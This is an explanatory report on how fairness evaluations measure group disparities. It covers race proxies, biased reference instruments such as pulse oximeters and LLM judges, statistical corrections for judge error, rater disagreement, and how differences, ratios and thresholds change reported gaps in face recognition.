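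Name audits poorly measure how a group's members fare on average. The names used in the study of 19 models were the most distinctive of each group, and many Black Americans have much less distinctive names. The algorithm in North Carolina mislabelled a third of Black voters as white even though it also used their surname and where they lived. A penalty for highly distinctive names shows that a model discriminates, but it may be much larger than the average penalty for Black users.

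### Race and skin tone in generated images

A generated face has no self-reported race, so auditors of image generators have to judge race by appearance. Mucher and colleagues gave three generators 150 prompts that named an occupation, a place or a surname, and made 100 images per prompt. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, put each face in a racial category, and the researchers compared the results with US census figures for that occupation, place or surname. On average, 31.0% of Flux Schnell's images would have to change category to match the census, compared with 31.2% for Imagen 4 Fast and 45.2% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo.

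These figures depend on how accurate the labels are. On a sample of 300 images, agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.79 between two human reviewers and averaged 0.72 between Gemini and the reviewers. Agreement was only 0.46 for the Hispanic category, and Gemini tended to label some faces as Hispanic that the reviewers considered white.

Changing the labels of 1% of a generator's images can change its average mismatch by at most one point, so the 0.2-point difference between Flux and Imagen is too small to rank them. It would take many more labelling errors to explain the difference between Flux and Stable Diffusion. If Flux's labels were right, at least 14% of Stable Diffusion's images would have to be mislabelled, all in ways that made the generator look worse.

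Stable Diffusion's images matched the census worst but had the widest range of skin tones. Faces that Gemini labelled Black had an average lightness of 31.5 (on a scale from 0 to 100) in Stable Diffusion's images, compared with 48.0 in Flux's and 50.1 in Imagen's. An audit that only counted Black faces would miss this difference.

Balestri found something similar in 3,200 images made with neutral prompts such as "a person". A face-analysis program labelled 95.9% of the people from Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image as white, and 96.9% of those from OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. But for the prompt "a person", the average skin tone in Google's images was more than 1.6 shades darker than in OpenAI's on the ten-shade Monk scale.

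Make-up may explain some of that difference. Balestri noticed that the generators often gave women blush, which makes skin measure as darker, and the program labelled 94% of the people in Google's images as women, compared with 29% in OpenAI's. Measured skin tone can therefore also be a proxy for pigment.

In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) treat race and skin tone separately. Their system adds racial labels to prompts because employment statistics use those categories, but it scores the images by skin tone. Because race and skin tone don't correspond one to one, Nizam and Davis calculate how far the images miss a target only when the target is defined in skin tones.

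### Measuring a disparity without knowing who is in which group

The best argument for proxies is that evaluators often have no other data on group membership. US lenders generally may not collect applicants' race for car loans or credit cards. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have told the company their race. Without some way of estimating race, nobody could check these systems for racial disparities. US regulators used race estimates based on surname and location in a case against the car lender Ally Bank, which settled for $98 million.

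Such methods give each person a probability of belonging to each group. An evaluator can turn these probabilities into labels by assigning a person to a group when that group's probability passes a threshold. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) proposes using the probabilities as weights instead, so that someone with a 70% chance of belonging to group A counts as 0.7 of a person in A and 0.3 in B.

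An example with two neighbourhoods of 100 loan applicants each shows the difference. The rich one has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has the reverse. The evaluator knows only where people live. The table shows the gap in approval rates between A and B, in percentage points, under three lending policies. The first two policies come from Chen and colleagues. This report adds the third policy and the last two rows, calculated in the same way.

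| | All rich-area applicants approved, no others | B favoured within each area | A favoured within each area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in rich area (A, B) | 100%, 100% | 70%, 80% | 80%, 70% |
| Approval in poor area (A, B) | 0%, 0% | 20%, 30% | 30%, 20% |
| True gap | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Gap using area as the label | 100 | 46 | 54 |
| Gap using weights | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| All gaps the data allow | 40 | −14 to 94 | −6 to 86 |

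Labelling people by area exaggerates the gap under every policy, because people in the rich area are more likely both to be labelled A and to get a loan. Weighting gives the right answer if the two groups have the same approval rate within each area. But it understates the gap if the lender favours A over B within an area, which is the kind of discrimination an auditor would want to find.

Chen and colleagues tested two ways of estimating race from location alone, using about 17 million mortgage applications for which the applicants' race was known. Assigning each applicant a single race overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting applicants by their probability of belonging to each race understated them. Changing the probability threshold for assigning a race also changed the result considerably.

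*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) calculates every disparity consistent with the data, and the last row of the table follows this approach. Under the second policy, the lender approves 73 people in the rich area. Only 30 people there belong to B, so between 43 and 70 of the approvals went to A. In the poor area, any number of the 27 approvals could have gone to A. In total, A received between 43 and 97 of the 100 approvals, so the gap could be anything from −14 to 94 points.

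The range of possible gaps narrows when the proxy clearly indicates either the group or the outcome. If area is the proxy and everyone in an area gets the same decision, only one gap is possible. In real mortgage data, with county and income as proxies, Kallus and colleagues got wide ranges that all included zero.

They had more success with an algorithm that recommends a high or low dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. Certain genetic variants are related both to race and to the dose a patient needs. Using these variants as proxies for race, they established that, among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm was less likely to recommend one if the patient was Asian. They could not tell whether the algorithm did better for white patients or for Black patients.

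Researchers can get a single answer by assuming more. Xin and colleagues describe a method by McCartan and colleagues that corrects the bias, provided surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race, location and other recorded characteristics. This assumption can easily fail among Asian Americans, for example, because surnames help distinguish Vietnamese from Indian families, whose incomes may differ. *ℓBISG* (2026), which predicts race from lists of surnames, derives the error in its own estimates when surname and outcome are related in this way.

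A proxy that guesses individuals' race more accurately doesn't necessarily give a more accurate disparity estimate. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) cites earlier evidence that the two kinds of accuracy are only weakly related. A method that makes few mistakes can estimate a disparity less accurately than one that makes many if its mistakes are more closely related to the outcome.

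LinkedIn uses weights, and it encrypts and then deletes the individual estimates so that no member is permanently assigned a race. Osoba and colleagues, who all worked at LinkedIn, found no statistically significant disparity in two of its ranking systems. This is weak evidence of equal treatment because, as they acknowledge, members whose surname and location reveal little about their race pull the measured gaps towards zero. They also count a disparity only when the groups' confidence intervals don't overlap, which is stricter than testing the difference directly.

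Xin and colleagues point to an alternative in which a trusted third party holds people's self-reported race and helps test for disparities without giving the company access to it. This would avoid guessing people's race, but only for those willing to report it. LinkedIn decided against relying only on the 6% who answered because they were a self-selected group.

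## When the reference instrument errs more for one group

Even when everyone is assigned to the right group, an evaluator can only find a system's errors by checking its output against a reference instrument, such as a blood test, a panel of raters or another model. If the reference is wrong more often for one group, the evaluator can miss a real disparity or report one that doesn't exist.

### Why blood tests revealed the oximeter problem

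Researchers could tell that pulse oximeters read too high on darker skin because they had arterial blood to compare them with. The laboratory analyser that measures SaO2 also uses light, but it shines the light through a blood sample, so the patient's skin can't affect the result.

The disparity that an evaluator observes depends on both instruments:

measured disparity = disparity in the device's bias − disparity in the reference's bias

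Suppose an oximeter reads 3 points too high on dark skin and has no bias on light skin. Comparing its readings with blood measurements would show a disparity of 3 points. But if the reference were a second oximeter that read 2.5 points too high on dark skin, the measured disparity would be only 0.5 points.

Even a good reference test provides no information about people who never have it. *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* used records of 24,504 COVID-19 patients who had a blood test within ten minutes of an oximeter reading. Hidden hypoxaemia occurred in 18.3% of Black patients, 20.9% of Hispanic patients and 13.0% of white patients. If doctors order blood tests mainly when the oximeter reading looks worrying, patients with falsely reassuring readings are the least likely to be tested, and records like these will miss many of the worst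 errors.

### When the oximeter is part of the reference

In sleep apnoea, a person's breathing repeatedly stops or becomes shallow during the night. Doctors measure its severity by counting these events per hour. Medicare and many private insurers in the US count a partial reduction in airflow only if oxygen saturation, measured by an oximeter, also drops by at least 4 points. The official count therefore depends on the oximeter's readings, so comparing the oximeter with that count can't reveal the oximeter's errors.

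A fall from 96% to 92% would still count if the oximeter read 2 points too high all night, because it would appear as a fall from 98% to 94%. But if the device responds too weakly to falling oxygen, as Putcha and colleagues' pig experiments suggest may happen under dark skin, the same fall might appear as 97% to 94% and not count.

Azarbarzin and colleagues at Mass General Brigham looked for such an effect in two large US cohorts. Their paper appeared in the *American Journal of Respiratory and Critical Care Medicine*, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026). They identified breathing events from airflow alone, then checked how many met the 4-point oxygen criterion. The proportion that met it was 21% lower in Black than in white participants in one cohort and 20% lower in the other.

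A difference of that size could affect who gets a diagnosis. Suppose a white patient and a Black patient each have 12 partial reductions in airflow an hour. If half of the white patient's events count, that patient scores 6, above the usual diagnostic threshold of 5. If 20% fewer events count for the Black patient, that patient scores 4.8, below the threshold.

Two findings suggest that the oximeter is at fault. When Azarbarzin and colleagues scored the events by heart-rate response, they found no comparable racial difference. The heart-rate score was also associated with cardiovascular events or death among Black participants in both cohorts, while the oxygen-based scores were not significantly associated with either. The second finding is limited evidence, because a significant result for one measure and a non-significant result for another don't establish that the two differ.

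But neither airflow nor heart rate measures oxygen. How far oxygen falls also depends on how long the breathing is reduced and how much oxygen the lungs hold, so Black participants' oxygen may really have fallen less. Arterial blood samples taken during the events would show whether it did, but they would be hard to collect from sleeping volunteers.

An earlier study, *Sex, but Not Race, Influences OSA Diagnosis* (Subramanian, Miner and colleagues, 2025), found no racial difference in 1,354 sleep studies from a Boston hospital. It compared the 4-point rule with a looser one that accepts either a 3-point drop in oxygen or a brief awakening visible in the brain's electrical activity. Among Black patients, 10.3% qualified only under the looser rule, compared with 11.9% of white patients. If the oximeter were missing oxygen drops in Black patients, their percentage should have been higher than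 that of white patients.

Both studies can be right. The looser rule also relies partly on the oximeter, so some patients may have failed both rules because of its errors. Black patients in the Boston sample also had more severe apnoea on average, as Subramanian and colleagues point out, and someone with 40 events an hour still gets a diagnosis if the oximeter misses a fifth of them. The oximeter could therefore miss many events but change few diagnoses at a hospital like this one. It would probably change more diagnoses among people with mild apnoea.

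### Labels that repeat the error

AI developers often train and test a system on the same kind of label. If the labels are wrong more often for one group, the system can learn those errors and still score well on the test.

US health programmes that used the cost of care as a proxy for need had this problem. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model that selected patients for extra help. The model looked fair when judged against cost, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. It looked unfair when judged against health, because Black patients at the score that led to automatic enrolment had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of the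 selected patients from 18% to 47%.

Human judgements can err in the same way. In the hate-speech datasets that Sap and colleagues studied in 2019, features of African American English were correlated with toxicity labels. Sabadin and colleagues recount that classifiers trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Testing such a classifier on more tweets labelled by the same raters would not reveal the problem, because the evaluator would count the errors it had learned from the raters as correct.

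### How a judge model can create or hide a gap

Evaluators of chatbots increasingly use a *judge model*, a language model or classifier that scores another model's outputs. Let h be the true share of harmful replies, d the judge's detection rate and f its false positive rate. The share of replies that the judge reports as harmful is then

r = d × h + f × (1 − h)

The table works through two invented evaluations, each with two groups of users.

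| | First evaluation, group A | First evaluation, group B | Second evaluation, group A | Second evaluation, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True harm rate (h) | 5% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Detection rate (d) | 90% | 90% | 90% | 45% |
| False positive rate (f) | 2% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Reported harm rate (r) | 6.4% | 12.1% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

In the first evaluation, the chatbot treats both groups equally, but the harm rate measured by the judge is almost twice as high for group B. Of 1,000 replies to group B, 50 are harmful, and the judge flags 45 of them. It also flags 76 of the 950 harmless replies, so most of its flags are wrong. A small difference in false positive rates has a large effect when harm is rare, because nearly all the replies are harmless and could be wrongly flagged.

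In the second evaluation, the chatbot harms group B twice as often as group A, but the judge misses so many of the group B cases that the groups look equal. An evaluator who checked only the flagged replies would find every flag correct in both groups and might well conclude that the judge was excellent. The missed cases are among the replies the judge passed, of which about 6% are harmful for group B, compared with about 0.5% for group A.

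### Evidence from dialects and languages

Differences as large as those in the first example are realistic. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* tested 19 models as raters on 20 messages, each written in both Standard American English and African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The two versions had the same content, so the correct verdict should usually be the same. On average, the models called the AAVE version toxic 9.1 percentage points more often and angry 15.3 points more often. Eighteen of the 19 rated AAVE as more toxic. Twenty short messages are a narrow sample, but models from nine organisations largely agreed, so a quirk of one model is unlikely to explain the result.

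The direction of the measured bias depended on whether the test varied names or dialect. When biographies differed only in the name, all 19 models rated people with Black-sounding names as more hireable than those with white-sounding names, by 3.1 points on average. When the texts differed in dialect, the models rated writers of African American Vernacular English as less hireable, by 30.5 points. The paper suggests that developers have trained models to avoid discriminating by name, which is well known and easy to test for, but not by dialect.

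The problem may also affect how chatbots learn, because developers often train them with *reward models*, which score possible replies. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites a study in which reward models were 4% less accurate on average for texts in African American English and often preferred the standard version.

Judges are also less dependable in some languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews studies in which judge models agreed with people less often in Bengali, Odia, Marathi and Punjabi. It also reports that Fu and Liu (2025) gave judges the same content in different languages and found an average kappa (agreement beyond chance) of only about 0.3. Low agreement alone doesn't show whether a judge overreports or underreports harm in a language, so evaluators can't use these figures to correct a measured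 gap.

Percent agreement can make a judge look more consistent than it is. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six judge models assess about 350 chatbot replies in English and in machine translations into five other languages. For replies about finance and similar subjects, the judge Command-A gave the same safety verdict across languages 98.7% of the time, but its Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09.

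The reason is that Command-A gave nearly all of these replies the same verdict. If a judge calls 1% of replies unsafe in each of two languages, but never the same replies, its verdicts still match 98% of the time. But a harm rate is based only on those rare unsafe verdicts. The judges were more consistent on replies about violence and other obvious harms, where four of the six had an alpha of at least 0.75 for safety. Some of the inconsistency may have come from the translations, and without human labels Vishnubhotla and colleagues couldn't tell in which language a judge was right.

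### Correcting the reported rates

An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can work backwards from the reported harm rate. Solving the equation above for h gives the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which its authors published in 1978:

h = (r − f) / (d − f)

In the first example, this gives (0.064 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.05 for group A and (0.121 − 0.08) / (0.90 − 0.08) = 0.05 for group B, so the apparent gap disappears. In the second example, the corrected rates are 5% and 10%, which reveals the hidden gap. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula works only if the judge does better than guessing, meaning that d is larger than f.

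To estimate d and f, the evaluator needs a sample of replies labelled by people or another trusted reference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calculates d as the share of harmful replies in the sample that the judge flagged, and f as the share of harmless ones that it flagged. A fairness evaluation needs such a sample for each group, drawn from both the flagged and the passed replies. Labellers shouldn't see the judge's verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which used a judge to check whether recommended products existed in a catalogue, acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which pulled the labels towards that verdict.

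The sample size needed depends mostly on the harmless replies. Suppose the evaluator in the first example labels 200 random replies to group B, of which 190 are harmless and 10 harmful. The corrected harm rate then has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, which is large for a true rate of 5%. Nearly all of that error comes from uncertainty about f. Reducing that part to one percentage point would take about 1,000 labelled harmless replies for group B and about 230 for group A, where false positives are rarer. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to divide labelling between harmless and harmful replies so that the final estimate is more precise.

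Published samples are often smaller. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), people labelled 164 pairs of comments from scientific reviews to check a model that decided whether two comments were similar. The model wrongly matched 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs. Its false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, so a sample of this size for each group couldn't reliably distinguish the judge's 2% from its 8% in the first example. The paper applied the result to 65,704 pairs, assuming that the error rates were the same throughout. A fairness evaluator can't assume that, because the error rates may differ between groups.

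With very few labels, the correction can give impossible answers. The study of product recommendations had only three labelled examples of titles missing from one film catalogue, and three of its four corrected rates for that catalogue were negative. The correction also fails when a judge reports no defects, because the formula can't turn a reported rate of zero into a positive one, whatever the judge's error rates. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that detected about a fifth of the defects in conversations with a transaction chatbot. In one batch it reported none, although human reviewers confirmed 23. A reported rate of zero for one group may therefore mean only that the judge can't detect harm to that group.

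If the evaluator has a random labelled sample from each group, the Rogan-Gladen correction may not be the best use of it. The 200 human labels for group B alone give an estimate of the harm rate with a standard error of about 1.5 points, compared with 2.4 for the corrected rate. A newer method, PPI++, combines the human labels with the judge's ratings. It starts from the harm rate in the human labels and adjusts it according to how the judge's reported rate in the full test differs from its rate in the labelled sample. With the same 200 labels and a very large set of judged replies, its standard error would be about 1.3 points.

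The older correction lets an evaluator reuse d and f in later tests without collecting new labels. But using the same values for different groups can make the measured gap less accurate. Suppose the evaluator in the first example measures the judge's errors on both groups together and uses a false positive rate of 5% for each. The corrected harm rates are 1.6% for group A and 8.4% for group B. The true gap is zero, but the correction widens the reported gap from 5.7 points to 6.7. This happens because applying the same correction to both groups divides the reported gap by d − f, which is less than 1.

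Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this problem in comparisons between AI models, and the arithmetic is the same for groups of people. Fiedler measures a judge's quality as d − f. In simulations where this was 0.3 for one model's answers and 0.6 for the other's, a shared correction produced a larger error than no correction at all. In a real test on biology questions, one judge's quality was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's, and a shared correction led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate. PPI++ performed much better in the simulations, but it needed labelled answers from each model. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's quality separately for each model before trusting any shared correction, and a fairness evaluator would have to do the same for each group.

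### When raters disagree about harm

The correction can only recover the harm rate that the human labellers would have reported. Blood oxygen has a true value that the reference should match, but there may be no true answer to whether a joke is harmful, and different people will label it differently.

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) created the DICES dataset to study these differences. In one part, more than 100 US raters of varied age, gender and ethnic background judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. Most safety datasets have only a few raters per item and keep only the majority verdict, which hides any differences between groups of raters. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) describe DIVE, a successor that applies the same approach to generated images. They found that demographic groups differed significantly in what they considered harmful,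 and that these differences depended on the context.

The result of a majority vote depends on who is on the panel, so it isn't neutral. Suppose 70% of a group's members and 30% of other people consider a post harmful. If members make up 20% of a large panel, 38% of the panel will call the post harmful and the majority label will be "harmless". If members make up 60%, the figure is 54% and the label will be "harmful".

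The choice of panel can also decide whether a filter appears unfair. In a hypothetical set of 100 posts about a minority group, most outsiders consider 50 harmful, while most members of the group object to only 30 of those 50. (*ModelCitizens* found differences in this direction.) A filter that flags exactly the 50 makes no errors by the outsiders' standard, but by the members' standard it wrongly flags 20 of 70 harmless posts, a false positive rate of 29%.

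Some disagreements disappear once the evaluator asks a more precise question. Shin (2026), in *Exposure is not manifestation*, tested two programs that detect bad behaviour by chatbots, such as flattering users or inventing shared memories. Each of 720 replies had two labels, one for whether the prompt had tried to induce the behaviour and one for whether a language model thought the behaviour had appeared. A small specialised program did better on the first label (AUC 0.80, against 0.72 for a large language model), and the large model did better on the second (0.81 against 0.69). Each label suits a legitimate question, but only about 61% of the replies to the inducing prompts showed the behaviour. Shin warns that the large model's lead on the second label may partly reflect agreement between two similar models, and says that human labels are needed to check this.

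Other disagreements are about values, and the evaluator has to decide whose judgement counts. There is a good case for asking the people the content targets, because they are more likely to know which words their group uses affectionately about itself and which phrases carry a hidden insult. But members of a group also disagree with one another, and a panel chosen only by identity may not represent them well.

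Giving every rater equal weight does not solve this problem. According to Sabadin and colleagues, Sap and colleagues found in a 2022 study that annotators with stronger racist beliefs tended to see less toxicity in anti-Black language and more in African American English. Including these raters in an average doesn't make it more neutral. Excluding them is also a value judgement, but an evaluator of a content filter can readily defend it because the filter is supposed to protect people from racism.

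Evaluators should therefore choose the panel of raters and explain the choice before they see the results. Otherwise they could try several panels and report the one that makes the system look best. They should also publish results separately for each group of raters. If raters from inside and outside the group that uses a dialect both find that a filter wrongly flags more posts in that dialect, the finding doesn't depend on which raters are right about harm. If only one group of raters finds this, evaluators should report the disparity as a disagreement about what counts as harm.

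## How differences, ratios and cut-offs change the size of a disparity

Even with the right groups and a sound reference instrument, an evaluator has to choose how to turn two error rates into one disparity. Suppose an update cuts a system's error rate from 10% to 2% for group A and from 5% to 0.5% for group B. The difference between the groups shrinks from 5 to 1.5 percentage points, but the ratio of group A's error rate to group B's grows from 2 to 4.

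| | Before the update | After the update | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in error rates | 5 points | 1.5 points | Smaller |
| Ratio of error rates | 2 | 4 | Larger |
| Ratio of success rates | 0.947 | 0.985 | Smaller |

The update removed 80% of group A's errors and 90% of group B's, so the ratio of A's error rate to B's rose. But group A started with a higher error rate, so its rate fell by more percentage points and the difference between the groups shrank. The ratio of success rates moved towards 1 because the system is now correct for nearly everyone in both groups.

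### When to use each measure

A difference shows how many extra people the system fails in one group compared with another. Per 1,000 people in each group, the system made 50 more errors for group A than for group B before the update and makes 15 more now. A hospital deciding whether to replace a device would want that number so it can weigh the extra patients affected against the cost of a replacement.

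A ratio of error rates shows how unevenly the remaining errors are split between the groups. If the groups are the same size, group A's share of all errors rose from 67% to 80%. That would matter to a developer looking for the cause, because the update removed a smaller share of group A's errors than of the other group's.

Ratios of success rates suit decisions about who gets a benefit, such as a job. Under the four-fifths rule, which US agencies adopted in 1978, a group's hiring rate counts as evidence of discrimination if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The same test would be nearly useless for rare errors. A system that fails 10% of one group and 0.1% of another has success rates of 90% and 99.9%. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, so the system passes easily, although its errors are 100 times as common in the first group.

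People have drawn different conclusions from the same face recognition results, depending on which measure they used. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms that decide whether two photographs show the same person. A *false match* occurs when an algorithm wrongly pairs two different people. In NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), false match rates for people from East Africa were up to 100 times the baseline. The Security Industry Association, a trade body, objected in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* (2020) that such figures look large only in relative terms, because outside Somalia nearly all the rates were below 1%. It cites an algorithm with a false match rate of 0.1% for Black women, which is ten times the rate for white men but only 0.09 percentage points higher.

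NIST used ratios for a technical reason, as the campaign site Privacy SOS explains. Each algorithm scores similarity on its own scale, so no single threshold works for all of them. NIST therefore set each algorithm's threshold to give the same false match rate for white men and compared other groups' rates with that baseline. The low absolute rates that the industry cites result partly from the baseline NIST chose.

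Whether a low rate is harmless also depends on how many comparisons the system makes. Unlocking a phone takes one, but a police search may compare a face with thousands of photographs. If f is the false match rate for one comparison and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match among N photographs is

1 − (1 − f)^N

The table applies this to two groups whose rates differ by a factor of ten, one in 100,000 for group A and one in a million for group B.

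| Photographs searched | Group A | Group B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.0001% | 0.0009 points | 10 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 8.5 points | 9.6 |
| 100,000 | 63.2% | 9.5% | 53.7 points | 6.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 100.0% | 63.2% | 36.8 points | 1.6 |

A very small difference between two groups' false match rates per comparison becomes large when the search covers a large database. As the database grows, the ratio between the groups' rates for the whole search eventually falls towards 1, because group A's rate cannot exceed 100%. Police can limit false matches in a large database by raising the match threshold. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) warns that the formula relating the per-comparison and search rates doesn't apply to all search algorithms. Someone whose photograph is in a police database still has reason to worry about a false match,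 even if the rate is below 1% per comparison.

Evaluators who want one score for both kinds of error face the same choice. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (2022) examines two such scores. The Swiss institute Idiap proposed the Fairness Discrepancy Rate, which uses differences, and NIST scientists proposed the Inequity Rate, which uses ratios. With equal weight on false matches and missed matches, they are

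Fairness Discrepancy Rate = 1 − ½ × (largest difference in false match rates + largest difference in miss rates)

Inequity Rate = √(largest ratio of false match rates × largest ratio of miss rates)

A perfectly even system scores 1 on both the Fairness Discrepancy Rate, which uses differences, and the Inequity Rate, which uses ratios. Suppose the false match rates for two groups are 0.1% and 0.001%, and the miss rates are 2% and 1%. The Fairness Discrepancy Rate is 0.9945, which looks almost perfect, while the Inequity Rate is 14. If a developer removed the hundredfold disparity in false matches, the Fairness Discrepancy Rate would rise only to 0.995, while the Inequity Rate would fall to 1.4. False matches have little effect on a score based on differences because they are so much rarer than misses.

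Ratios become unstable when the lower rate is close to zero and undefined when it reaches zero. The international standard for these tests, ISO/IEC (2024), defines both a difference and a ratio for comparing two groups, without recommending one over the other.

The simplest solution is to publish the rates themselves, so that readers can calculate either the difference or the ratio. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, an ongoing comparison of algorithms, does this for the best-served and worst-served groups, although most of its other measures are ratios. In *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, Singal (2026) reports that disparities persisted in the results NIST released in September 2026.

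### Why the cut-off matters

Suppose a system scores people from two groups. Both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, but group A's average is 0.3 standard deviations higher. The table shows the share of each group that scores above different cut-offs. The cut-offs are measured in standard deviations above group B's average.

| Cut-off | Group A | Group B | Difference | Ratio |
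|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.8% | 50.0% | 11.8 points | 1.2 |
| 1 | 24.2% | 15.9% | 8.3 points | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4.5% | 2.3% | 2.2 points | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.35% | 0.13% | 0.2 points | 2.6 |

The scores are the same in every row. As the cut-off rises, the difference shrinks and the ratio grows, because a bell curve thins out faster further from its centre. A company that raised its cut-off could truthfully say the disparity had shrunk, citing the difference, while critics citing the ratio could just as truthfully say it had grown. Near the middle of the curves, a small shift in scores can produce a large difference in rates, as it did with the oximeters in the EXAKT study.

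We can also calculate the distance between the curves from the error rates. In the opening example, error rates of 10% and 5% correspond to curves 0.36 standard deviations apart, while 2% and 0.5% correspond to 0.52. If the distance had stayed at 0.36 while group B's error rate fell to 0.5%, group A's would have fallen to about 1.3%, a ratio of 2.7. The rest of the rise, from 2.7 to 4, would mean that the update helped group B more. This holds only if the scores follow bell curves with equal spreads, which an evaluator would need to check.

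According to NIST, false match rates in face recognition differ between groups when an algorithm's similarity scores are shifted for one group relative to another. This happens even with good photographs.

### Thresholds in police face recognition

British police search for suspects by comparing a photograph with custody images in the Police National Database. For *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, tested the algorithm the police use by photographing 401 volunteers and searching for them among about 180,000 images. In some searches the database contained a photograph of the volunteer, which the algorithm should have found. In the others it did not, so any match was a false positive. The differences and ratios below are calculated from the laboratory's rates.

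| Threshold | False positives, Black | False positives, white | Difference | Ratio | Missed matches, Black | Missed matches, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 51.0% | 11.6% | 39.4 points | 4.4 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 0.75 | 23.7% | 2.4% | 21.3 points | 9.9 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 0.80 | 5.5% | 0.04% | 5.5 points | About 140 | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| 0.85 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.6 points | Undefined | 3.2% | 3.1% |
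| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 points | Undefined | 13.1% | 8.7% |

When the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.75, the difference between the two groups' rates almost halves, but their ratio more than doubles. The rates at both thresholds fit two bell curves roughly 1.2 standard deviations apart, so the underlying disparity may hardly have changed.

The ratio of 140 at a threshold of 0.80 is much less reliable. The standard error of the false positive rate for white volunteers is as large as the rate itself, which suggests that only one of the 168 had any false positives. A second such volunteer would have halved the ratio to about 70. If the curves were still about 1.25 standard deviations apart, we would expect a rate of around 0.2% for white volunteers and a ratio of 25. The disparity itself is not in doubt, because a difference this large would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

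Wilding and Boffey reported in the news article *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at some settings. At a setting of 0.80, the rates were 9.9% and 0.1%. Because 0.1% is rounded, the true ratio in the test could be anything from about 66 to 198, while the difference is close to 9.8 percentage points either way.

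At a threshold of 0.90 there were no false positives, but the algorithm missed more of the Black volunteers in the database than of the white ones. A threshold of 0.85 almost eliminated the gaps between the two groups in both false positives and missed matches. However, most of the test photographs were of good quality, and police often work with worse ones, so 0.85 may not work as well in practice.

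Wilding and Boffey report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the order the following month after forces complained of losing leads. The share of searches that returned a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%. We can't tell from these figures how many correct matches the police lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 removed 92% of false positives and less than 1% of correct matches. Police probably lost a larger share of correct matches than that, since poor photographs tend to get lower scores. The police database also has more than 19 million images, about 100 times as many as the test, so false positives would be more common at any given threshold.

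The size of the disparity also changes when we count the people affected. A false positive puts at risk people in the database who resemble the person in the photograph, usually members of the same group. When the laboratory gave each combination of ethnicity and sex equal weight, at a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false candidates and white men 4%. When it weighted the searches by arrest numbers instead, the shares were 9% and 29%. White men would then be the largest group among the people wrongly suggested, but they also account for 69% of those arrests. Black women account for 1%, so their share of the false candidates would still be about nine times their share of arrests.

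The consequences depend on what officers do with a match. In November 2026, a police inspectorate found that some investigators did not know they needed further evidence before acting on a match, and that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

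### Absolute limits and live cameras

Live face recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) counts a system as equitable if differences between groups are either not statistically significant or too small to matter in practice. To judge whether differences were too small to matter, the laboratory used police guidance that fewer than one in 1,000 people should trigger a false alert.

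At a threshold of 50, Black women had the most false alerts. Their expected rate was 0.27% with a watchlist of 18,000 faces and 0.027% with one of 1,800, so the laboratory judged the system inequitable with the longer list and equitable with the shorter one. It calculated these rates by dividing the results for a list of 180,000 faces by 10 and by 100, which leaves the ratio between any two groups unchanged.

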